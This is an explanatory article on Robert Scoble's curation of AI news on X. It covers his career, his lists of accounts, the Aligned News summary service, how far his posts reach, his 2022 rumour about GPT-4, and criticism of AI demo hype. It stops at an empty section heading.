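# Robert Scoble's curation of AI news, lists and model releases on X

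## Who Robert Scoble is and what the account posts

Robert Scoble is an American technology blogger and author who follows the artificial intelligence industry on X (formerly Twitter). Under the name Scobleizer, he posts many times a day about new AI models, startups and product demonstrations, and he keeps large lists of the people and companies he thinks worth reading. A news service, Aligned News, automatically summarises the posts from those lists. Before this, Scoble spent two decades showing new technology to potential users, sometimes on his own blog and sometimes as an employee of a technology company.

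### From the Scobleizer blog to AI

Scoble grew up about a kilometre from Apple's head office in Silicon Valley and studied journalism at San Jose State University, which he left in 1993 without a degree. Later in the 1990s he worked for a computer programming magazine and helped run its conferences. He told the AI podcast Behind The Bots in September 2023 that two of the speakers talked him into blogging. He started the Scobleizer blog in December 2000, when, by his estimate, only a couple of hundred blogs existed. For about five years, he said, his was the blog where startups "had to come and get launched". He also said that he was the first to link to TechCrunch, later a leading startup news site, and that Apple's voice assistant Siri launched on his show. These are Scoble's own recollections, but there is outside evidence for some of his fame. The Economist called him "a minor celebrity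 among geeks worldwide" in February 2005.

Microsoft hired Scoble in June 2003. He says the company let him carry a $250 video camera into anybody's office and ask what they were doing, and that he recorded 600 interviews this way, "from Bill Gates to the janitor". The Economist wrote that he had made Microsoft look "marginally but noticeably less evil", above all to independent software developers.

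He left in June 2006 for PodTech, an online video company, and in March 2008 launched two video shows for the business magazine Fast Company, one of them shot entirely on mobile phones. A year later he joined the web-hosting firm Rackspace, where he worked on Building 43, a community site promoting startups. In 2016 he moved to UploadVR, a virtual reality company. His books reflect the same shifts of interest. *Naked Conversations* (2006), written with Shel Israel, was about corporate blogging, and *Age of Context* (2013), also with Israel, was about phones, sensors and privacy. *The Fourth Transformation* (2016) was the first to name artificial intelligence in its subtitle, alongside augmented reality, the overlaying of digital images on the physical world. *The Infinite Retina* (2020), with Irena Cronin, was also about augmented reality.

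The turn to AI was therefore gradual, but it was well advanced by September 2023, when Scoble told Behind The Bots that he had a list of 3,300 AI startups. The hosts also announced that he would have a new podcast the following month. Improve the News Foundation's short biography, *robert scoble*, describes his work for various tech startups as a "futurist and strategic advisor". Someone who both advises and recommends startups may have a stake in some of those he recommends, so readers need to know which ones.

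### Evangelist, reporter, tester

Scoble's title at Microsoft was technical evangelist. Mike Murray of Apple coined the term "software evangelist" in the early 1980s, when the company needed outside programmers to write software for the Macintosh, which had almost none. Guy Kawasaki, the best-known holder of the job, said it meant persuading programmers with "fervor and zeal (but never money)". Microsoft created its own version of the role in 1987. An evangelist shows people what a technology could do for them and teaches them to use it, in the hope that enough of them will adopt it to make it a standard. The work combines sales and training, and it requires technical knowledge because programmers are hard to persuade without it.

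A reporter is supposed to check a company's claims about its product with people who have no stake in the answer, and to publish what they say even if the company dislikes it. A product tester independently runs the same tasks on the product and its rivals, and publishes the failures along with the successes. An evangelist can be honest without doing either, because the job is to be enthusiastic about the product, and nobody expects an evangelist to look for customers who returned it.

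Scoble no longer evangelises for one employer, so he has no single product to defend and can praise competing companies. But his material comes from founders who are willing to talk to him, which gives him some reason to stay on good terms with them. This is an inference from how he works, not evidence that he has ever softened a judgement.

### Lists, reposts and five terms

X is a logical place to do this. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), the people who make AI news often debate and explain it on X, and occasionally break it there, before other media catch up. Posts cover model releases, research papers, demos, hiring and senior executives' departures. Someone who reads the right few thousand accounts can see much of the industry's news as it happens.

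An X list is a named group of accounts whose posts a reader can open as a separate feed. A repost shares another person's post, unchanged, with one's own followers, and a quote post adds a comment. A user can do any of these without saying whether the original claim is true or whether they have any way of knowing.

Deedy Das, an investor at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, posted on X that he was blown away by Marblism, a tool that builds apps from written prompts. In an episode of his podcast, *Unaligned with Robert Scoble*, Scoble says the post caught his attention and led him to talk with Marblism's founder, Ulric Musset.

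Curation means choosing which people and items others should pay attention to, as Scoble did when he picked Marblism over other topics that day. Amplification means passing an item on so that more people see it, whether or not anyone has checked it. Scoble did this when he published the interview with a link to the company's site. Curation and amplification usually happen together, but a person can add an account to a list without ever reposting from it.

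A demo shows a product, live or on video, under conditions its maker chooses. If Musset had typed in his own prompt and a working app had appeared, that demo would have shown that the tool can succeed at least once, on a task its founder had reason to think it could handle. Verification means testing a claim independently of whoever made it. For Marblism, someone with no tie to the company might write fifty app descriptions in advance, run them all and count how many apps worked.

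The hype cycle, in which expectations rise beyond the evidence and then correction or disappointment follows, takes longer to unfold. Suppose a hundred accounts share the one good app, readers conclude they no longer need programmers, and a month later they find that most of their own apps break. This can happen without anyone lying. Each person shared something they had seen, and expectations grew because people weren't sharing the failures.

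Scoble has openly acknowledged that he lists AI products he hasn't used. When one of the hosts of Behind The Bots complained about the difficulty of keeping up with so many, he answered that he had "only used a dozen of these tools", and that he had built the list. The list had 3,300 entries, so a company's inclusion was evidence that Scoble had noticed it, but almost never that he had used its product. No one could test that many products, and a directory of companies is useful even if its compiler has tried none of them.

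### What the posts offer as evidence

The posts are of roughly four kinds: model release notices, comments on company news, startup demos and predictions. It is hard to say how many there are of each. The texxr archive, which files X posts under news stories, lists the same post under several stories, so its total doesn't show how many posts Scoble wrote. For the last three kinds, his recorded interviews are more informative than a post of one or two lines, because he tends to give his reasons in conversation.

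Scoble's posts about model releases can be very brief. In March 2026 he posted that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was "getting great reviews". The post included no score, reviewer's name or example of a task that GPT-5.4 does better than the previous model. It may well have reported opinion accurately, but people who review a model in its first hours are often its keenest users or people to whom the developer gave early access, and their opinion can differ from the general view a few weeks later. A reader deciding whether to switch models would have to find the reviews.

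Scoble's evidence for company news is usually the company's own announcement. On the morning of the September 2023 interview, Amazon announced a version of its Alexa assistant built on a large language model, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 3. "Two bombs just fell this morning," Scoble told the hosts, adding that a better Alexa would come soon. An announcement is excellent evidence of what a company intends to sell, but much weaker evidence of when the product will arrive or how well it will work. Scoble also fills in what companies leave out. He said Apple was silent about AI because it was not ready, and that it always comes late and does things better than anyone else. This is a long-time observer's interpretation of Apple's habits, and he named no source for it.

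Scoble sometimes quotes figures from memory. To show how much a model can compress, he cited the head of Stability AI, who had said at a launch that the company's Stable Diffusion took in 100,000 gigabytes of data. Scoble first said the result was under one gigabyte, then said it was a couple of gigabytes. He also called Stable Diffusion an example of a large language model, though it generates images. His broad point about compression still holds, but the figure came from the person selling the product, and Scoble repeated it slightly less accurately than he had heard it.

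Scoble covers startup demos most fully on the Unaligned podcast, which he bills as "The AI startup interview podcast". It had reached its 23rd episode by mid-2024. In each of episodes 18 to 23, he interviews a guest about their own company or project, from classroom tools to customer feedback software, and the episode notes link to the guest's site.

Episode 23 is the most concrete of these. Mehul Nariyawala, founder of the robot vacuum maker Matic, came to Scoble's home to show the machine at length, and Scoble called it the best example he had seen of AI and computer vision changing consumer electronics. His reasons were that it does not clog with pet hair, get stuck on cords or chew up an expensive rug, and that it scans the home in 3D as it goes. A demo in a customer's living room is better evidence than one on a stage because the founder did not lay out the furniture. It can show the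 vacuum steering around a cord, but it would take weeks of pet hair to find out whether the rollers clog. The episode notes also don't mention a side-by-side test against another vacuum.

Scoble uses some of the products he recommends, and he says more about those. During the Behind The Bots interview he was running Rewind, an app that makes a searchable record of everything on a computer's screen and everything its user says. He praised it as a memory aid, but he also called such constant recording "a huge privacy problem" and said that security people objected to an app that could see their passwords. His comments come from using the product, though they don't amount to a test of it, and makers tend to leave warnings like his out of their demos.

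Scoble's predictions give outsiders the least evidence to inspect. In the same interview, he said that within five years people would be wearing augmented reality glasses because the experience would be so much better than a flat screen that they would have to. He based this on prototypes he had seen. That access is worth something, but few of his listeners had it, and they can't examine what he saw. Even a good prototype doesn't settle the price, the battery life or whether people want to wear the glasses. As evidence of AI's general pace, he pointed to his list and said these startups had not existed a year earlier. He was speaking loosely, since OpenAI, his first example, dates from 2015. A longer list may also reflect more searching by Scoble rather than more new companies.

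In June 2026 the news aggregator Digg published an analysis of 200 of the account's recent posts. AI startups were the largest topic, at 24.4%, followed by the AI community on X at 23.9% and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at 23.3%. The most common tone was "informing", at 30.6%. None of these percentages works out to a whole number of posts out of 200, but all four do out of 180 (44, 43, 42 and 55 posts), so Digg's software probably left about twenty posts out of the calculation.

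These labels were assigned by machine, and the three topics are only one post apart, which is too little to rank them by. A post about a startup that makes agents could reasonably go under either heading. Nearly a quarter of the posts concerned the AI community on X itself, which fits an account whose owner spends much of his effort deciding whom to read. Posting consistently on a narrow subject is also standard advice for building an audience there. AlphaGrowth's *HOW TO GAIN INFLUENCE ON X with Robert Scoble* (2025), a live audio session from that April aimed mainly at people in the cryptocurrency business, included this advice, though the published summary credits it to the speakers as a group. The "informing" label describes how a post sounds, so a false claim about a new model, stated in an even tone, could get it as easily as a true one.

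## The X lists and the Aligned News service built on them

Scoble has made lists of people to read on X since the platform first allowed it. X, then called Twitter, began releasing its Lists feature to most of its 60 million users in the week of 26 October 2009, according to *How Twitter Lists Brings Back Human-Curated Directories and Reveals Influence* (Boulton, 2009). Within days, Scoble had made seven of the 14 most-followed lists, by the count in The Next Web's *The Most Popular Lists On Twitter* (2009). Twitter's list of its own staff came first, with 28,402 followers. Scoble's "most influential in tech" was second, with 1,207, and he also had popular lists of founders, venture capitalists, pundits and tech news outlets.

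He now has 63 lists, which supply Aligned News with its material. The service describes them as hand-picked and refined over 19 years, and says they cover more than 100,000 accounts belonging to researchers, founders, investors, companies and people in robotics. X's list feature was only 17 years old in 2026, so Scoble may be including the time he had already spent on Twitter deciding whom to follow.

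### Who gets onto a list

Some of the early lists had fairly clear criteria. An eWeek slideshow put the tech news brands list at nearly 500 sources, from the New York Times to TechCrunch, and anyone could check whether an outlet on it covered technology. Pingdom quoted Scoble as saying that his list of influential people was for those who "make stuff happen in and to the technology industry". He had to decide who fit that description, so the list was useful to people who trusted his judgment.

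Scoble now also claims to have 13,000 AI founders on his lists. That number, too, depends on how "AI founder" is defined. Someone who started a company to train its own models surely counts, but it is less clear whether a consultant who resells a chatbot does, or a founder whose startup closed last year.

In September 2023, Scoble had 3,300 AI startups on his lists. On the podcast The Agentic Insider, in an episode dated to July 2025 by its references to that week's news, he said he had lists of "all the companies in the AI space" and that there were 6,600 so far, exactly double the number 22 months earlier. Thirteen thousand founders would be about two per company, which is plausible, although the founder and company figures come from different years and both are Scoble's own.

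AI Biz Hour's *Robert Scoble on AI Agents, Autonomous Tech, and Our Rapidly Approaching Future* (2024) gives another figure, 28,000 AI industry professionals. The newsletter is dated May 2024 but discusses Manus, an AI agent released in March 2025, so the interview probably took place in 2025. The difference between 28,000 and 100,000 is not evidence of growth, because the larger number also includes technology and science accounts outside AI.

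If each of 100,000 accounts posted once a day, a person spending five seconds on each post would need about 139 hours to read one day's posts. Scoble told AI Biz Hour that he had built the lists "for the AI agents", whereas the 2009 lists were for people to read.

### From posts to summaries

According to Aligned News, its software first collects 3,000 to 7,000 posts from the lists in a single sweep, then searches them for more than 100 keywords. Keywords miss relevant posts that use other words, so the software also searches by meaning. This kind of search typically turns each text into a long series of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. A post about "a machine that folds shirts" could then come up in a search for household robots, though it contains neither word. Next, the software flags subjects that recur across several lists. Finally, AI writes summaries and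 sorts them into sections.

API Evangelist's *Aligned News*, an independent profile of the service's developer tools, describes the service's output. Stories cover breaking news, Signals are patterns the software has spotted early, Reports are longer pieces about trends, and Bundles group related stories by theme. Each signal can carry one of seven badges: bullish, caution, critical, signal, interview, vc or action. None of them is for claims that someone has independently tested. A "caution" badge might mean that a claim is doubtful, or just that the news is bad for somebody.

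Aligned News has three tiers. Free users get headlines, summaries, signal badges and report summaries. Pro users get the full text and developer access, and Enterprise customers also get team accounts, priority support and custom analysis. API Evangelist's feature list doesn't include prices.

Developer access means an API through which other programs can request stories or search the archive. Aligned News also offers a small downloadable program that connects the API to AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for such tools to draw on outside data. A programmer could ask Claude what robotics founders were discussing that morning, and Claude would fetch the answer from Aligned News, so the programmer would not have to open X to read the lists.

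API Evangelist gave the service 41.3 points out of 100 on 17 October 2026, a grade it calls "developing". The score measures how well a company documents its tools for developers and their software, not whether its news is accurate. The profile also names the companies that supply hosting, data storage, logins and payments. It doesn't mention Levangie Labs, which also has a part in Aligned News, so it doesn't help establish who wrote the software that selects and summarises the posts.

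The way the service presents itself seems to have changed little since July 2026. API Evangelist's October profile gives 63 lists and more than 100,000 accounts, the same figures that PulseAugur's *AI safety concerns rise as coding evolves and AI news products emerge* repeated in June. The lists themselves may well have changed without the description needing an update, since "more than 100,000" would still be true at 130,000.

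### How much of the industry is in a sweep

The 7,000 posts in the largest sweep could come from at most 7% of the 100,000 accounts, and those in the smallest sweep from at most 3%. The real shares must be lower because some people post many times a day. For example, 500 accounts, or 0.5% of the total, could fill the smallest sweep by posting six times each.

This isn't necessarily a fault, since most accounts are silent at any given hour and repeated sweeps will reach more of them. But the 100,000 figure is the size of the pool the software can draw on, and any one summary reflects the people who happened to post, with extra weight for those who post the most. A founder launching a product and an investor who owns part of the company have an obvious reason to post often, while a researcher halfway through a long experiment has less to say.

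### Forty posts, one source

The step that flags recurring subjects has a weakness. In an invented example, a startup announces on X that its AI agent can do a small company's monthly bookkeeping without mistakes. By noon, 40 accounts on five of Scoble's lists have repeated the claim, including several of the startup's employees, its investors, some friendly founders, a few researchers who find it interesting and two newsletters.

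Software that looks for subjects recurring across lists would find a strong pattern here, even though all 40 accounts got the claim from the company and none of their owners has used the agent for bookkeeping. Suppose three bookkeepers with no connection to the startup then try the agent on last month's books, and each posts about finding errors. They would be three independent sources against one, but the software would probably miss them because there are only three posts and the bookkeepers may not be on any of the lists.

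Spreading the 40 posts over five lists adds less evidence than it seems to, because the lists are not independent. Founders follow their investors, investors follow researchers, and newsletter writers follow all of them. The pattern measures attention, which is useful for seeing what the industry is excited about today. To measure evidence, the software would have to trace each claim back to its earliest post and count the separate origins. Aligned News' outline of its method doesn't include that step.

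The figures for Aligned News have also spread in this way. PulseAugur took them from a Korean post on the social network Mastodon, which summarised an X post by an account called TechFollow. API Evangelist compiled its profile of the service from the service's own public material. Both give the figure of "100,000 accounts", but neither claims to have counted them, so their agreement is not evidence of two separate counts.

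PulseAugur's page also shows what can go wrong when software writes the news. Google's Gemini model combined three unrelated posts into one item: the one about Scoble, one about how programmers work, and one that pointed to a quotation from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about AI risk. The item's headline was that AI safety concerns were rising, though none of the posts reported a rise in anything. PulseAugur is a separate service with its own software, so this error isn't evidence of how often Aligned News makes mistakes. But the same kind of error could occur wherever a model has to make one story out of posts by people who weren't talking to each other.

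### What outsiders can and can't check

Anyone on X can follow Scoble's lists and see who is on them, but the totals are much harder to interpret. If the 100,000 figure counts list entries and the average account is on two lists, there are only 50,000 accounts. Some of those will belong to people who have changed careers or stopped posting, and Scoble would have to keep removing them for the number to stay meaningful. Outsiders also have no error rate for the summaries.

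A reader could partly check the lists and summaries by sampling them. With 100 names picked at random from the founders lists, a reader could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share had founded an AI company and what share had posted in the past three months. Comparing 100 randomly chosen summaries with the posts they came from would give a similar estimate of their accuracy. This would take a few days, and Aligned News could do it more easily than anyone else.

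No such sample would show who is missing from the lists altogether. Manton Reece wrote in *AI news without using X* (2026) that the AI community was still overwhelmingly on X, which is the best argument for building a news service on X lists. But Reece, who runs the blogging service Micro.blog, had stopped posting on X more than a decade earlier. He had got into the habit of checking it for AI news and really disliked doing so. Someone who reads X without posting contributes nothing to a sweep, however much they know, and the software can't collect what people write only on their own blogs.

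Reece also complained that X's API had become more unpredictable under Elon Musk. That matters to Aligned News because it needs thousands of posts from X for every sweep and has no control over X's terms for using them.

Language and geography narrow the selection further. Scoble told The Agentic Insider that China's big cities were ahead in robotics and that a Chinese model was then at the top of the leaderboard. But X is blocked in mainland China. If an engineer in Shenzhen explains a new robot hand in Chinese on WeChat, the news will reach Scoble's lists only if someone else posts it on X, often the company's international marketing account. The lists may therefore be weakest on the views of Chinese robotics engineers, even though Scoble considers their industry ahead.

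Boulton predicted in 2009 that lists would leave many Twitter users feeling excluded. He also quoted Todd Zeigler of the Bivings Report, a technology blog, who thought that listing someone was more of an endorsement than following them and expected people to start gaming the system as a result. The incentive is stronger now, because a place on one of Scoble's lists can also get a startup's posts into a news service.

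### What human selection adds

The case for the lists is that choosing the right accounts takes long practice. SiliconANGLE (2009) asked why anyone should compile a list of influential people in tech when Scoble had already done it. AI Counsel, an admiring newsletter that interviewed him about Aligned News, recommended it as AI news "curated with his singular experience". The praise has some merit, because a search for "AI founder" across all of X would bring in spammers and people selling courses. Scoble can leave them out because he has spent two decades meeting the people who build things.

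A public list is easy to copy, but the copy is hard to keep up to date, because someone has to notice when a researcher leaves a big laboratory to start a company or a once-useful account starts posting only advertisements. Boulton reported that the blogger Anil Dash compared Twitter lists to the old human-edited web directories, such as Yahoo's, and hoped programmers would build tools to revive the idea. Aligned News is close to what Dash had in mind. But those directories lost out to search engines as the web outgrew their editors, and 100,000 accounts are a lot for one person to track. Software can read the posts, but Scoble still has to decide which accounts belong on the lists.

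Supporters can also argue that the lists turn up companies before funding databases do. These databases typically add a startup when it raises money, but by then its founder may have been posting prototypes for months. On The Agentic Insider, Scoble described a 20-year-old whose AI had designed a skyscraper, including the earthquake and wind analysis, in under 20 minutes. A funding database could easily miss someone like that, but Scoble didn't name him or say whether the lists had led to their meeting.

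The claim is plausible, and Scoble is in a good position to test it. He could take a hundred startups that later raised money and publish the date he listed each one next to the date of its first funding round. He would also need to show how many of the companies he listed at the same time failed, because a list of 6,600 companies will include some future successes simply because of its size.

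## How far the posts reach and what part they play in hype

Scoble had 585,800 followers on X, according to Digg's June 2026 profile of him, and roughly that many people could see one of his posts. The view count shows how often a post appears on someone's screen, and a list of well-known followers shows whether any of his potential readers have standing in AI. These are all measures of reach. Influence is harder to establish, because it means someone did or believed something they otherwise wouldn't have.

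### Followers, views and well-placed readers

Scoble's follower count may overstate his reach because his account is old. Some of the people who followed him for news about blogging or virtual reality will have since lost interest or stopped opening X, and they may still count as followers. Some people on X also follow others mainly in the hope of being followed back, but the 50,000 accounts Scoble followed in June 2026 would make up less than 9% of his followers even if all of them had followed him back.

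One of Scoble's posts from 20 June 2026 had 1,100 views that day, equal to about 0.2% of his follower count, and no reposts. The final total was probably higher, but even ten times as many views would equal only about 2%. Other posts may have done much better. A low share is unsurprising for an account that posts many times a day, since few followers would see everything. One post is too few to estimate his usual audience, but it shows that half a million followers don't guarantee even a few thousand views soon after posting.

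Digg's count of Scoble's influential followers is more impressive. Of the accounts Digg considers the top ones in AI, 421 followed him, including Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the ImageNet picture database, and former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. Digg ranked Scoble 323rd in AI. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, the relaunched site began with 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, a set it built from X's record of who is connected to whom. If the set was still that size in June, about 42% of it followed Scoble.

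Engadget doesn't explain how Digg ranks the 1,000. If the ranking also depends on who follows whom, it adds little information beyond the 421 followers. It would also measure standing on X, so an excellent researcher who never posts would rank low. A follow is also weak evidence of attention, since it takes one click that may have been made ten years ago. Li's follow doesn't show that she has read anything by Scoble this year.

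By early December 2026, Digg listed Scoble in 424 stories, more than one a day since the relaunch. ChatAI's *Digg Returns With a New Mission* describes a site that ranks AI news by activity on X, using engagement and trending discussions among prominent people. An account that comments on most of the day's big stories will turn up in many of them, whether its owner broke the news or repeated it hours later.

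### What two other accounts did for research papers

Measuring the effect of an account's attention requires estimating what would have happened without it. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) tried to do this for AI research in *Position*, also known as "Tweets to Citations". They looked for X accounts that had large audiences, regularly shared newly posted papers and didn't focus on self-promotion. Only two qualified, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki.

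The researchers collected papers that AK and Komatsuzaki had shared between December 2018 and October 2023. They paired each with a paper on a similar topic from the same venue and year, by authors of similar prominence. This gave 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 in the comparison group. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

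Weissburg and colleagues checked whether AK and Komatsuzaki had simply picked better papers. They compared peer-review scores for 939 of the pairs and found no significant difference between shared and unshared papers. To adjust for review scores, they subtracted the proportion of papers with high scores from the proportion that became highly cited in each group, and treated the difference between the two results as the effect of sharing. Before this adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half and nine points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjusted effects were smaller but still above zero.

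The adjustment works only if review scores capture the other things that attract citations. A paper with a surprising result and a free demo might appeal to both AK and later researchers but get an ordinary score from reviewers. Weissburg and colleagues also cite randomised trials in which tweeting about papers had no significant effect on citations. Those trials chose papers at random, so influencers could not favour ones likely to be cited anyway. But the trials covered other fields, and AK and Komatsuzaki have many more followers than the accounts in earlier research.

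We can't infer Scoble's effect from the study, partly because he wasn't in it. He posts mainly about companies and products, and startups have no standard measure of success like a citation count. It would also be difficult to match each startup he posted about with a similar one he had ignored. The paper's data end in October 2023, so even its findings about AK and Komatsuzaki are historical. They were also sharing papers that anyone could read, whereas Scoble's best-known AI rumour concerned a model that almost nobody could use.

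### The GPT-4 rumour

On 20 August 2022, Scoble posted that a friend had access to GPT-4, OpenAI's next language model, but couldn't talk about it because of a non-disclosure agreement. He wrote that the friend had been about to tell him everything and then "remembered who he was talking to", a joke about Scoble's reputation for publishing what he hears. The post implied that there was a secret worth knowing but gave no details about the model.

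That autumn, Analytics India Magazine's *GPT-4 is Almost Here, And it Looks Better than Anything Else* quoted the post as a sign that OpenAI was giving a small group early access. The magazine called this "anecdotal evidence of sorts" and warned that excitement, or the lack of a reliable test, could have influenced it. It then speculated that GPT-4 might be a bigger leap than from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The caution was sensible, but it came well below a headline that compared GPT-4 with everything else, and the article gave no test result to support that comparison.

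The article's opening also closely resembles that of *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley* (Romero, 2022), a newsletter dated 11 November. Both describe OpenAI's two years of near-silence in similar words and then say it is over. Romero had heard from several sources that GPT-4 was "almost ready", while several sources in the magazine hint that it is "already out". The wording suggests that the magazine was working from Romero's newsletter. If so, the rumour became stronger in the retelling without any new information.

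In *What is GPT-4 (and When?)*, published on the AI publishing site Towards AI, Karhade took Scoble's post as a sign that OpenAI might have given a closed group access to GPT-4. Because some months had passed since August, he guessed that the model had reached a beta version or even an early release candidate, and he said openly that this was a guess. It rested on the passing of time and one remark by Scoble about one unnamed friend.

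### Was the rumour right?

Some people did have early access to GPT-4. Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's original funders, wrote on the website of the venture capital firm Greylock that in July 2022, a month before Scoble's post, he had asked GPT-4 for a joke about restaurant inspectors. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of training to August, so Hoffman presumably used an unfinished version. The company also began recruiting outside experts in August to test the model, and eventually engaged more than 50. Thompson (2023), in *GPT 4*, complained that "friends" of OpenAI, including the payments company Stripe, had received access the same month.

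Scoble's story remains unconfirmed because nobody has publicly identified his friend. It is quite believable, though, since Scoble needed to know only one of the people who had access.

Nathan Labenz, whose video company Waymark was an OpenAI customer, gave a much fuller account on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about two weeks after GPT-4's public release, in the episode *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. He heard about a customer preview in late August 2022. The model had a code name, but he soon guessed what it was because it was obviously better than its predecessors. It could write a Waymark video script from instructions alone, which no earlier model had come close to doing, and it wrote opening sentences of exactly seven words when he asked for them. He also described role-playing a consultation with GPT-4 as his dentist, and its advice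 closely matched what a real dentist had recommended.

Labenz was an enthusiast who chose his own tests, but he described specific tasks, said what earlier models had done with them, and reported serious faults. GPT-4 still made things up, and the early version would answer a question about how to kill as many people as possible. Doubters could try the same kinds of task once the model was public, whereas Scoble's August post gave readers nothing to try.

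OpenAI's own results also show a large improvement. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, against 213 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. It answered 86.4% of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects correctly, up from 70.0%, and solved 67.0% of short programming tasks, up from 48.1%. But GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination or on two Advanced Placement English exams.

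The most famous of these results, GPT-4's bar exam score, also looked less impressive later. OpenAI put it at around the 90th percentile. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a 2023 reanalysis by Martinez put it at the 68th percentile among people who took the exam in July and the 45th among qualified attorneys. Even so, GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had placed in the bottom 10%.

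Scoble's rumour often appears alongside a false one from other people. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, said he expected, from talking to OpenAI, that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That would be more than 500 times GPT-3's 175 billion. A chart comparing the two figures went viral. In a January 2023 interview with StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the chart "complete bullshit", according to an article in The Verge that TechYes reposted. OpenAI did not give the model's size in its report. Thompson's estimate, drawn from leaks, is 1.76 trillion, which would make the rumoured figure more than 50 times too high.

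| Rumour in 2022 | Who passed it on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A few people already have access | Scoble | True |
| Release between December and February | Romero | Released on 14 March 2023 |
| About 100 trillion parameters | Feldman | Altman rejected the figure |
| Text only | Analytics India Magazine, from unnamed sources | Accepts images as well as text |

Scoble's rumour was the most accurate of the four, partly because he claimed the least. It shows that he knew people close to OpenAI, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to follow him. But one correct rumour doesn't establish how often his rumours are correct, because people tend to remember the ones that came true.

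The episode also shows how access can bring someone an audience. Thompson quotes OpenAI's warning about the limited release of its image generator DALL-E 2, that people "may establish online followings based on their use of the technology". Scoble got into a magazine by knowing someone who had used GPT-4, without claiming to have used it himself. He later appeared on Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in *Scouting the AI Revolution with Robert Scoble*. An invitation from someone who had tested GPT-4 for two months is better evidence of Scoble's standing than a follow, because the host had to choose to spend time on him.

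### Posters, companies and newspapers

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how the hype around ChatGPT developed between its release in November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis looked for recurring themes in the websites of six chatbot providers, public comments by 17 prominent tech figures and 86 New York Times articles, and concluded that companies, famous individuals and journalists had built the hype together, with the public as a willing audience.

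OpenAI, Elon Musk and The New York Times each played a different part in the hype. OpenAI's landing page had the invitation "Ask me anything", although the first ChatGPT could not look anything up. Musk called ChatGPT "scary good" on a platform where he had more than a hundred million followers, at least 170 times as many as Scoble had in 2026. The New York Times described the competition among tech companies as a battle, and used that language more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him.

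Scoble is not one of the 17 people Bareis chose. This doesn't prove that he had no effect, because Bareis picked prominent people who refer to one another, mostly chief executives, investors and well-known thinkers, and didn't aim for a complete list. Bareis also argues that "A hyper alone cannot cause a hype", since users and journalists have to spread the claims. In his GPT-4 post, Scoble belongs mainly to this second group, because he had neither built nor tried the model and was reporting that someone else had.

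The post probably made little difference to expectations of GPT-4. By November, Romero was hearing about the model from several sources. Fortune (2023) reported that people had known for at least a year that OpenAI was working on it, and that ChatGPT's unexpected success then massively increased the hype. Altman responded by trying to lower expectations. He would almost certainly have faced the same speculation if Scoble had never posted, because millions of people were now using an OpenAI product and wondering what came next.

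Bareis's study can't show how much any one person contributed to the hype, because close reading shows which themes recur but not how many people adopted them from whom. Bareis leaves the network analysis of individual hypers to future work. Scoble's post is also hard to fit to the study's account of a hyper as someone who exaggerates for attention or money without caring what is true. The post attracted attention, but its claim about access was not exaggerated.

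The episode also doesn't follow the usual hype cycle closely. Altman said that people were "begging to be disappointed" and would be, and anyone who had believed GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters had reason to be. Yet the model was a large improvement on most of OpenAI's tests, so it was both overhyped and very good. Bareis notes that critics regard the hype curve from the consulting firm Gartner as a "folk theory" without an empirical basis.

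Bareis's main remedy is to ignore hypers or deny them a platform, because even criticism brings them attention. Anyone who ignored Scoble in August 2022 missed a correct tip about GPT-4 but lost very little, because most people couldn't use the model for almost seven more months and his post gave them no way to prepare for it.

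## The criticism that demos are passed on without checking

The criticism of Scoble's posts, put as an argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scoble's posts make demos more visible.
2. He often hasn't tested the products first.
3. Demos tend to make products look better than they are.
4. Therefore his readers come to expect more than the evidence supports.

No substantial published critique seems to make this case against Scoble's AI posts by name. The criticism is reconstructed here from general complaints about AI hype, and the closest thing to a charge against Scoble is his own remark. In February 2026 he called Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, "a counterbalance to my hyping of so much AI stuff". He may have been joking about himself, and he didn't say that he had misled anyone, but the remark suggests he knows his posts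 are one-sided.

### A complaint about other people

*The Influentists*, a January 2026 essay on carette.xyz, makes the general complaint. Its main example is Jaana Dogan, a respected Google engineer, who posted on X that she had described a problem in coordinating many AI agents to the programming tool Claude Code, and it had generated "what we built last year in an hour". Two days later she added that her team had already built several versions, and that coding agents did well when prompted with the best ideas that had survived. By then many programmers had taken the first post as bad news about their jobs. The essay points out that the result was a proof of concept, far from ready for real use.

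The essay defines "influentists" as members of a technical community who use their large audiences to spread claims that are at best unproven. They present an anecdote as a general truth, rarely share the code or data behind it, and word the claim vaguely enough to "clarify" it later. Another example is Galen Hunt of Microsoft, who announced a goal of using AI to rewrite the company's C and C++ codebases in another language by 2030, then said it was only a research project. The essay does not mention Scoble.

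Some of the description still fits Scoble. His post that GPT-5.4 was "getting great reviews" gave readers nothing they could reproduce. But Dogan had run the experiment herself, and her first post left out details she knew, while Scoble usually passes on other people's results and may never have known what the founder left out. Coding tools have improved a great deal since January, so Dogan's claim is less surprising now, but a reader would still want to know how much of the design she had supplied.

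### The robots that served drinks

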